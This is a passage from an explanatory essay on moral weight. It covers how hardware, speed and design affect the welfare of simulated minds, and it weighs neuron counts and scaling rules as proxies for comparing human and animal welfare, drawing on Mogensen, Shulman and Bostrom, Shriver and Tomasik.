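Extra hardware might also make a single experience larger. *Experience size* argues that even a theory on which only good and bad feelings matter should consider their size as well as their intensity. For example, a person with both hands in icy water may be worse off than someone with one hand in it, even if the pain is no more intense. A simulated brain might need more hardware to feel pain in both hands, but it would have to use that hardware to represent the second hand. Making the existing wires thicker wouldn't make the pain larger.

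### The same mind at twice the speed

An engineer can also use better hardware to run a single mind faster. Suppose the toothache lasts an hour at normal speed. On a machine twice as fast, the same program finishes in 30 minutes, but the patient has the same thoughts and her simulated clock still advances by an hour. The faster toothache is half as bad if what matters is time on a clock outside the simulation, but equally bad if what matters is felt time. The Global Priorities Institute lists the choice between these two measures as an open question.

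In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that felt time is the right measure, though many people find it obvious. Felt duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who is in pain for six minutes is no better off if she thinks it was five. The experience itself has to differ, and Mogensen considers two theories of how.

According to one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. This might explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the few seconds before the car stopped lasted about five minutes. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the thoughts that come with it are faster.

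On the other theory, experience consists of separate frames, as a film does, and an event feels longer if it takes up more frames. Mogensen objects that a mind could apparently have continuous experience, with no frames to count. More frames per second might still make a pain worse if there are unnoticed gaps of unconsciousness between them, because the extra frames would fill some of the gaps. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, filling all the gaps would make the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. With frames of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 40, the limit is 5, so filling the gaps could hardly make a fast computer's pain a million times worse. The badness of the pain would also then depend on how much clock time it fills.

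Simulated minds seem to provide the best case for using felt time to measure happiness and suffering. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds. Some simulations finish in less than an hour and others take decades, but they all feel the same from the inside. It is natural to conclude that they contain the same amount of happiness and suffering.

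One argument for this conclusion is that the simulated women couldn't tell their experiences apart. But to compare two experiences, we have to decide which moments to match. If we match them by clock time, the women are having quite different experiences ten minutes after they start. If we match them by felt time, we are assuming that felt time is the right measure.

We can't allow just any matching either. Suppose one mind feels a constant pain for one second and another feels the same pain for two, and neither remembers anything for longer than a few milliseconds. If we match each moment t in the shorter pain with the moment 2t in the longer one, the two moments in every pair feel the same, yet two seconds of this pain seem worse than one.

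The other argument relies on computationalism. A Turing machine goes through a series of states, and its formal description doesn't specify how long each one lasts. Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation also cover which state must follow which, but not how quickly. The fast and slow machines can therefore perform the same computation, and a computationalist might infer that they produce equal amounts of pain.

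Mogensen rejects this inference without rejecting computationalism. A formal description leaves out time, but time may still make a difference to a mind running on a machine. Similarly, a railway map may show only the order of the stations, even though some journeys take longer than others. Defenders of computational theories of the mind also add assumptions about how long the brain needs for each operation, so that their models can describe thinking as it happens.

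Duplication supports Mogensen on this point. Two brain simulators can perform exactly the same computation and together contain twice as much pain as one. The kind of computation might therefore determine what an experience is like but not how much of it there is. A computationalist then needs some other reason to think that running a program more slowly doesn't increase the amount of experience.

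Extreme cases may give the best reason not to measure how bad pain is by clock time. If the simulator ran a billion times more slowly, an hour of toothache would take about 114,000 years. It is hard to believe that this would be a billion times worse, since the patient would go through exactly the same thoughts and complaints. If the simulator ran a million times faster, the hour would take 3.6 milliseconds, and measuring by clock time would imply that a torturer could make torture almost harmless by using a faster processor.

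Clock time is also hard to apply to ordinary computers, which often switch between programs. Suppose a machine runs two simulated patients at normal speed by switching between them thousands of times a second. To count the hours of pain, we would have to know whether each patient is still in pain while the processor is working on the other.

Mogensen admits that the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to give up, and he doesn't claim to have shown that clock time matters instead. He gives some credence to a third possibility, that neither kind of duration matters in itself. Longer pains may usually be worse because of some deeper property, which might be the same whenever the computation is the same. The faster toothache would then be as bad as the slower one because they share this property, rather than because they feel equally long.

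It still seems most plausible that a fast run of the toothache program is as bad as a slow one, although computationalism alone doesn't establish this. If so, a machine's speed affects how much is at stake, because a machine that runs the program over and over produces twice as much pain per day if it runs twice as fast.

### Minds that make better use of resources

This calculation assumes that the program stays the same, but engineers could design new kinds of minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human can from the same resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain more from every sacrifice than other people lose. A super-beneficiary can have more to gain than we do without having a higher moral status.

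Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including needing fewer resources to be copied and kept alive. For example, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life.

More hardware could also produce more experience by running a mind faster. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands or even millions of times faster than ours, and they measure the benefit in subjective time, an assumption Mogensen questions. But they also cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first require nearly twice as much hardware. So even if they are right about subjective time, an engineer could get about as much experience by running a second copy instead. A faster machine does benefit a mind that already exists,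 though, which may matter to people who care about making existing people happy but not about creating new happy people.

Other methods could get more wellbeing out of the same machine. Boredom and tolerance limit human pleasures, but engineers might leave them out of digital minds. Human pains may also be more intense than human pleasures for evolutionary reasons. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of ever reproducing, whereas no meal improves those chances nearly as much in the same time. Engineers could perhaps design minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. They could even design a mind that wants only for a particular red button to be pressed at least once. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, that mind would need very few resources to fare well, though some philosophers would deny that satisfying such a strange desire makes a life better.

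The size of each mind could matter too. To illustrate, suppose a mind that costs c has welfare cᵃ. A budget of B buys B/c such minds, so the total welfare is

(B / c) × cᵃ = B × cᵃ⁻¹.

Suppose a mind's welfare equals the amount of computation it uses, raised to the power a. If a is 1/2, 100 units of computation produce 100 units of welfare when divided equally among 100 minds, but only 10 when one large mind uses them all. If a is 2, the small minds still produce 100 units of welfare, while the large one produces 10,000. The amount of computation alone determines total welfare only if a is exactly 1.

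Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient at producing welfare, though they don't claim to know how welfare increases with cost. They also note that much of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people and to have the same moral status. An engineer might therefore be able to leave out much of a brain's machinery without reducing its capacity for welfare.

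If super-beneficiaries already existed, then under a simple utilitarian theory we should give them everything and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which they receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. A utilitarian who cares about total welfare would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might be content too if digital minds made the world vastly richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times everything we have today.

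The same efficiency could produce enormous suffering, since a machine that can hold a thousand happy minds could presumably hold a thousand suffering ones. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include safeguards against this in any such compromise, even if the safeguards left humans somewhat worse off.

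## Neuron counts and the moral weight of animals

Some people use neuron counts to compare the welfare of humans and chickens when deciding which to help. This is the main practical use of processing capacity as a moral measure. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so in the simplest version of the method, a human's welfare counts for about 390 times as much as a chicken's.

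The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, uses the method in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, a *Reason* magazine article about the book, he wants a rough way to allow for differences in how well or badly an animal's life can go. A beetle with 50,000 neurons gets very little weight. Shriver points out that none of the prominent advocates he discusses, including MacAskill, thinks that moral weight depends directly on neurons. They use neuron counts as a proxy, just as economists use income as a proxy for welfare because it is easier to measure. Someone who thinks that only experience matters can therefore use neuron counts without contradicting herself.

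MacAskill puts the neuron count at 80 billion for a human and 200 million for a chicken. The world's eight billion people then have 6.4 × 10²⁰ neurons in total, and the 25 billion chickens alive at any time have 5 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of 128 to 1. When he includes the other farmed animals, the ratio falls to 30 to 1. Wild fish, however, have 17 times as many neurons in total as people. These totals don't show where help would do the most good, because that depends on how much each animal or person would benefit.

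Shriver gives an example that takes this into account. On a scale from 1 to 10, we can raise the welfare of 10 humans from 6 to 8, or do the same for 5,000 chickens. If a chicken's unit is worth 1/390 of a human's, the totals are:

humans: 10 × 2 = 20

chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 1/390 ≈ 25.6

Shriver calculates a total of 12.82 for the chickens and concludes that we should help the humans. But that total counts one unit per chicken, and each chicken gains two. The correct total is 25.64, so the method implies that we should help the chickens, as it would for any number of chickens above 3,900.

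The effect of dividing the chickens' units by 390 also depends on what a unit measures. If a unit is a fixed amount of pleasure or pain, the division means caring less about a pain because a chicken has it. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whose work Tomasik discusses on Reducing Suffering, distinguishes giving less consideration to equal interests from recognising that some interests are weaker. For neuron counts to be a proxy for experience, each species' units must be measured on a scale from the worst to the best it can feel, and a chicken's range must be about 390 times narrower than ours.

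### Which neurons to count

A neuron count is only a rough guide to how much a brain can process. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* lists other influences, including the number of connections between neurons, the distance between neurons and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these favour small brains. Neuron counts are convenient partly because they omit these factors, which nobody can yet measure in full across a whole brain.

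An animal's weight also depends on which neurons are counted. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, so counting all neurons would make one elephant count for about three people. But on the cortical neuron counts used in the surveys of animals' moral value, one person counts for 2.9 elephants. The choice of count changes an elephant's weight almost ninefold.

Shriver assumes that moral weight depends only on conscious experiences that feel good or bad. On that assumption, we should count only the neurons that contribute to such experiences, and anyone who counts neurons in the whole brain has to assume that these neurons increase in proportion to the rest. Tomasik offers a little evidence for this. He notes that the brain regions that heighten pleasure occupy about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a thousandfold difference that roughly matches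 the difference in total neurons. But this evidence covers only mammals, and it compares volumes, which are an imperfect guide to neuron counts because neurons vary in size.

### Intelligence

One argument for using neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. Bees make the first claim less convincing, because with only about a million neurons they can adapt to new tasks, recognise an object through one sense after learning about it through another, and play. Tomasik also cites a count of distinct behaviours in which honeybee workers had 59, moose 22 and De Brazza's monkeys 44, though bottlenose dolphins had 123. These counts depend partly on judgements about what to treat as one behaviour, since biting an intruder and removing a dead bee each count as one.

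The claim that intelligence increases moral weight is also doubtful if only good and bad feelings matter. Intelligence can make pain easier to bear, as when a patient at the dentist's tells herself that it will be over in a minute, which a dog at the vet's can't do. But it can also make suffering worse, since only someone who understands a diagnosis can dread it for months, so its overall effect could be to increase or reduce suffering.

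Someone who rejects Shriver's assumption can value intelligence more directly. If conscious thought or the ability to plan a life gives a being higher moral status, most humans have a higher status than most chickens. But that status would depend on the abilities themselves, and a neuron count is a poor guide to whether an animal has them.

Differences among humans are a further problem for tying moral weight to neuron counts. We don't think that a clever person's toothache matters more than a slow person's, or that a child's matters less than her teacher's. Men have slightly larger brains than women on average, but we don't conclude that men's pains matter slightly more. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebral cortex to treat severe epilepsy. If moral weight were proportional to cortical neurons, the child's welfare would matter about half as much after the operation.

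Tomasik describes the reply that we have good practical reasons to treat all people as equals, because the belief that some people are superior has caused immense suffering. This explains why governments shouldn't weigh citizens by neuron count, but not why the child's later toothaches seem just as bad as her earlier ones.

A better reply is that the proxy is meant for comparing species. Price is a fair guide to whether a vehicle is a bicycle or a car, even if it doesn't show which of two similar cars is better. Similarly, neuron counts might separate humans from beetles without ranking humans. But this reply implies that something other than neuron count determines how much a being matters, and the child is still a difficult case because she has lost so many neurons at once.

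### More intense experience

A more direct argument is that larger brains produce more intense pleasure and pain. People can say how much something hurts, so human studies can provide evidence. Shriver cites an experiment in which healthy volunteers gained grey matter in several brain regions after repeated painful stimulation over eight days. Another study found that people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to painful heat. But chronic pain is more often associated with reduced volume in pain-related regions, so there is no consistent relationship between brain volume and how much people suffer.

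Brain activity doesn't provide a simple measure either. Within one person, more activity in certain regions usually goes with more pain, but two people who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 may have very different brain scans. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise acute physical pain from brain scans, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The pattern it used included reduced activity in some places as well as increased activity in others. Shriver concludes that the pattern of activity matters much more than the amount.

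These studies are better evidence about people than about chickens, because human brains differ relatively little in size. Having 390 times as many neurons could make a large difference to experience even if the smaller differences among volunteers show no clear effect. Still, the results don't support the idea that more neurons mean more pain, so advocates of using neuron counts as a proxy need other evidence.

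Shriver also asks us to imagine a circuit of eight neurons in which one direct connection is replaced with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The circuit now has 62.5% more neurons but gives the same output for every input. It is hard to believe that a pain involving this circuit would be 62.5% worse, just as it was hard to believe that thicker wires would worsen a simulated toothache. A defender of the proxy can answer that evolution tends to eliminate useless neurons, so the extra ones in real brains probably do something. But their function may be unrelated to pain, such as distinguishing smells or controlling a tail.

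Extra neurons might instead let an animal make finer distinctions between better and worse. Suppose one animal can feel 10 levels of pain and another can feel 100. Shriver explains that the philosopher Henry Shevlin has suggested two ways to understand the difference. The additional levels might lie between the same extremes, like the millimetre marks on a ruler, or they might make the scale longer. Only a longer scale would let the animal suffer more at its worst, and we have no particular reason to think the scale gets longer.

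### Thresholds

Pain presumably requires some minimum of neural processing. An animal may have to represent where its body is damaged, register how bad the damage is and respond accordingly, and these tasks all take neurons. A species with more neurons is therefore more likely to have what pain requires.

But a threshold gives no reason to think that neurons beyond it matter. If 100,000 neurons were enough for pain, an animal with 200 million might feel no more pain than one with 150,000. We can also test many abilities directly. For example, researchers have proposed that an animal may be conscious if it can learn to connect two events separated by a gap in time. When an animal with few neurons passes such a test, the result is better evidence of whether it is conscious than its neuron count.

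### Several minds in one brain

Larger brains might also contain more minds. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, examines the idea that parts of a person's brain have their own experiences, which the person never notices. The argument is that some groups of neurons would be conscious if they worked alone, and that becoming part of a larger conscious system doesn't stop them being conscious.

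Carl Shulman's comparison with insects gives the first premise some support. He argues that human brains contain many parts at least as complex as an insect's whole brain, and insects may be conscious. A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block makes the second premise easier to accept. In it, a billion people in China use radios to play the part of the neurons in one giant mind. Block meant this as an objection to functionalism, but if the giant mind were conscious, the people in it would presumably still be conscious.

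Suppose there would be one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons. A human would then have about 390 of them and a chicken would have one. Even if we think that each premise has only a 20% chance of being true, and treat the two chances as independent, the expected number of minds in a human brain is

0.2 × 0.2 × 390 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 16.6.

On these assumptions, a human would count for about 17 times as much as a chicken, although the argument is probably unsound.

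Fischer and colleagues think that 20% is too high. On standard functionalist theories, a state is a pain partly because of its connections to the senses, other mental states and behaviour, and few groups of neurons have the right connections. Even if the subsystems are conscious, they needn't suffer whenever the person does. For example, the part of her brain that recognises faces may work normally while she has a toothache.

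The argument may also make little difference to what we should do. Open Philanthropy once estimated that, if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, campaigns to make companies treat chickens better do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. If we divide that figure by 390, the campaigns still do about 26 times as much good. People who think that very small groups of neurons can be conscious will also find it hard to ignore other small creatures. The average human body has 1.5 to 2.5 million mites living on it, which together may have about 1% as many neurons as a human brain.

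### Mouse+ and the fruit fly

Tomasik describes on Reducing Suffering a simpler argument from Robert Wiblin for giving larger brains more weight. Wiblin compares a mouse with a Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can do and more, so it seems that the extra machinery should add some moral weight.

That depends on what the machinery does. If it multiplies random numbers, it adds nothing we have found reason to value. If it allows Mouse+ to enjoy music, Mouse+ may have a better life, but a pinch on the tail wouldn't necessarily hurt it more than it hurts the mouse. The argument also doesn't show how much extra weight Mouse+ should get, and it is difficult to apply to real species. Chickens can see colours that humans can't, so a human doesn't have everything a chicken has plus more.

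How well neuron count works as a proxy for moral weight depends on whether we are comparing a single injury or a whole life. Tomasik illustrates this with made-up numbers, treating a human brain as a million parts, each the size of an insect's brain and able to suffer a little. On average, 100,000 of these parts are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises the number to 200,000, so it adds 100,000 suffering parts rather than a million. Over a lifetime, the person's total suffering would still be proportional to the number of parts. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?* adds that an elephant can have more welfare than an ant partly because it lives longer, which a neuron count leaves out.

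Shulman argues for giving larger brains at least proportionally more weight. He guesses that if we connected many separate brains into a single integrated mind, it would matter at least about as much as all the separate minds did together. Joining the brains of 390 chickens would give a mind with about as many neurons as a human brain, and on this view it would count for at least as much as 390 chickens.

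This is plausible if each brain keeps its own experiences after we connect them. But integration might replace 390 pains with one, which need not be 390 times as bad. As we saw, Bostrom argues that separating the parts of a computer can create a second mind. In a 2012 note on the forum post *Sentience and brain size* (2009), Tomasik says he might accept that dividing a mind in two doubles its moral weight, since there is no law of conservation of consciousness. The parts of a human brain also specialise in different tasks, so it isn't a collection of chicken brains.

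Tomasik's main argument for small brains is about how much a pain matters to the animal that feels it. He has almost a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so more neurons may respond when he stubs his toe than when an electric shock kills a fly. Yet the stubbed toe is trivial to him, while the fly's pain, if it feels any, may be the most overwhelming thing in its world.

He develops the point by comparing a man called Harry with a snail called Sam. Harry is exercising to music, which produces 500 signals of pleasure, and barely notices 50 signals of pain from his knee. Sam is approaching something attractive, which produces five signals of pleasure, when a shock produces 50 signals of pain and he recoils at once. Shulman replied that if Harry's pleasures and pains all became 10 times weaker, he could go on making much the same choices, but he would remember his earlier feelings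 as stronger and more important. Tomasik answers that Sam, too, would remember stronger feelings if his became 10 times weaker.

Both seem to be right, which suggests that behaviour can't settle the matter. An animal's choices show how strong its feelings are relative to each other, but not relative to another animal's. If evolution had made every feeling in a species 10 times stronger, its members might behave exactly as they do now.

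But how bad something is on an animal's own scale can't be all that matters. Computer processors contain a circuit called a branch predictor, which predicts the instructions the processor will need next. If we treat predicting correctly as the circuit's only goal, every wrong prediction is the worst thing that can happen to it. Tomasik, who raises this problem himself, thinks a wrong prediction is trivial compared with a conscious zebra being torn to pieces. We could exclude the circuit by requiring a minimum of complexity and treating every animal above it equally, but then a tiny difference in complexity could determine whether an animal counted fully or not at all.

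Tomasik remains undecided about brain size. As a rough compromise, he suggests weighting animals by n²ᐟ⁵, where n is the number of neurons. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, so under this rule a human counts 100 times as much.

### Four rules for one pair of animals

Tomasik's compromise is one of a family of rules that make an animal's weight proportional to nᵃ. The larger a is, the more the rule favours big brains. The table applies four of these rules to Shriver's example, in which the 10 humans gain 20 units of welfare.

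| Rule | a | Chickens that count as much as one human | Gain for 5,000 chickens, in human units | What the rule assumes about experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | The best and worst feelings are as strong in a chicken as in a human |
| Square root | 1/2 | about 20 | about 506 | Each additional neuron adds less than the one before |
| Linear | 1 | 390 | 25.6 | Every neuron adds the same amount |
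| Square | 2 | about 152,000 | 0.07 | Experience grows with the number of pairs of neurons |

One argument for equal weighting is evolutionary. According to Shriver, the philosopher Tatjana Višak suggests that feelings reflect how good or bad a situation is for an animal's survival and reproduction, compared with its alternatives. Being burned alive is as disastrous for a beetle's survival and reproduction as for a person's, so it might feel equally bad. But the beetle's pain only needs to outweigh its other feelings, as Sam's example shows, so it could be much weaker than ours.

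The square root accounts for the way large brains repeat many circuits and use many neurons to run a large body. One speculative derivation starts with N identical brains controlling one body, which produces N times as much feeling and sends the muscles a signal N times as strong. For the animal to behave as before, evolution would have to reduce the response by a factor of N, by weakening the feelings, making the muscles less responsive to them, or both. If each change contributed a factor of √N, the total feeling would be N/√N, or √N times the original. But we have no evidence that evolution would split the reduction equally.

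Linear weighting makes sense if an experience is the sum of small contributions from separate neurons. Shriver objects that the same neuron could be part of a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for neither. A neuron contributes no suffering by itself, so adding neurons gives us no reason to expect more suffering until we know what they do together.

If moral weight depends on how neurons work together, it might grow faster than the number of neurons. A brain with n neurons would have n² possible connections if every neuron could connect to every other and to itself. Real brains have far fewer, since a human neuron has only about 7,000 connections on average. If neurons in other species had the same average, the total number of connections would be proportional to n, and so would a moral weight based on that total.

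Moral weight may not scale with neuron count in the same way for brains of every size. A brain taken apart into separate neurons presumably feels nothing, so weight must sometimes grow faster than the number of neurons. But Tomasik imagines a scientist who moves half of your brain into another body and gets both halves working as people. Most of us would probably care more about the two people together than we did about you alone, which suggests that weight grows more slowly than the number of neurons at human size.

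Linear weighting, which some people choose because it seems to put humans safely ahead, may give ants more total weight than humanity if ants can feel anything. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment. If the average ant has 100,000 neurons, ants have 2 × 10²¹ between them, about three times as many as all humans have. Weighting by the square root of neuron count would give ants well over a thousand times humanity's total weight.

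### Choosing without knowing the right rule

Someone unsure which rule is right might take an average. Suppose she thinks that equal and linear weighting are equally likely. If she counts a human as 1, a chicken's expected weight is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/390 ≈ 0.501,

so a human counts for about two chickens. But if she counts a chicken as 1, a human's expected weight is

½ × 1 + ½ × 390 = 195.5.

The same beliefs now imply that a human counts for almost 200 chickens. If she could help either 10 humans or 500 chickens by the same number of units each, she should help the chickens according to the first calculation and the humans according to the second. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* warns that holding the value of human welfare fixed tends to favour other animals. We know what human pain is like from our own experience, which is some reason to use it as the fixed point,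 but she would need to defend that choice before relying on the average.

Shriver recommends using neuron counts alongside other considerations, such as tests of what animals can learn and do, and leaving some room for the possibility that all animals count equally. He also thinks neuron counts would improve on the usual practice in economics, which is to give animals no weight.

Some decisions don't require precise moral weights. Shriver repeats Scott Alexander's estimate that a cow provides 405,000 calories of beef and a chicken 3,000 calories of meat, so it takes 135 chickens to replace one cow. A cow has about six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken, so it counts for one chicken on equal weighting, 2.4 on the square-root rule, six on linear weighting and 36 if we square the numbers. Eating beef instead of chicken therefore does less harm to farm animals on all four rules, at least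 if cows and chickens suffer for about the same length of time and about equally badly by their own standards.

But cattle do more damage to the climate, so we need to know how much chickens matter compared with people to decide whether switching from chicken to beef is worth it. Eating one cow instead of 135 chickens is as good as sparing 134 people the same treatment on equal weighting, and about a third of one person on linear weighting.
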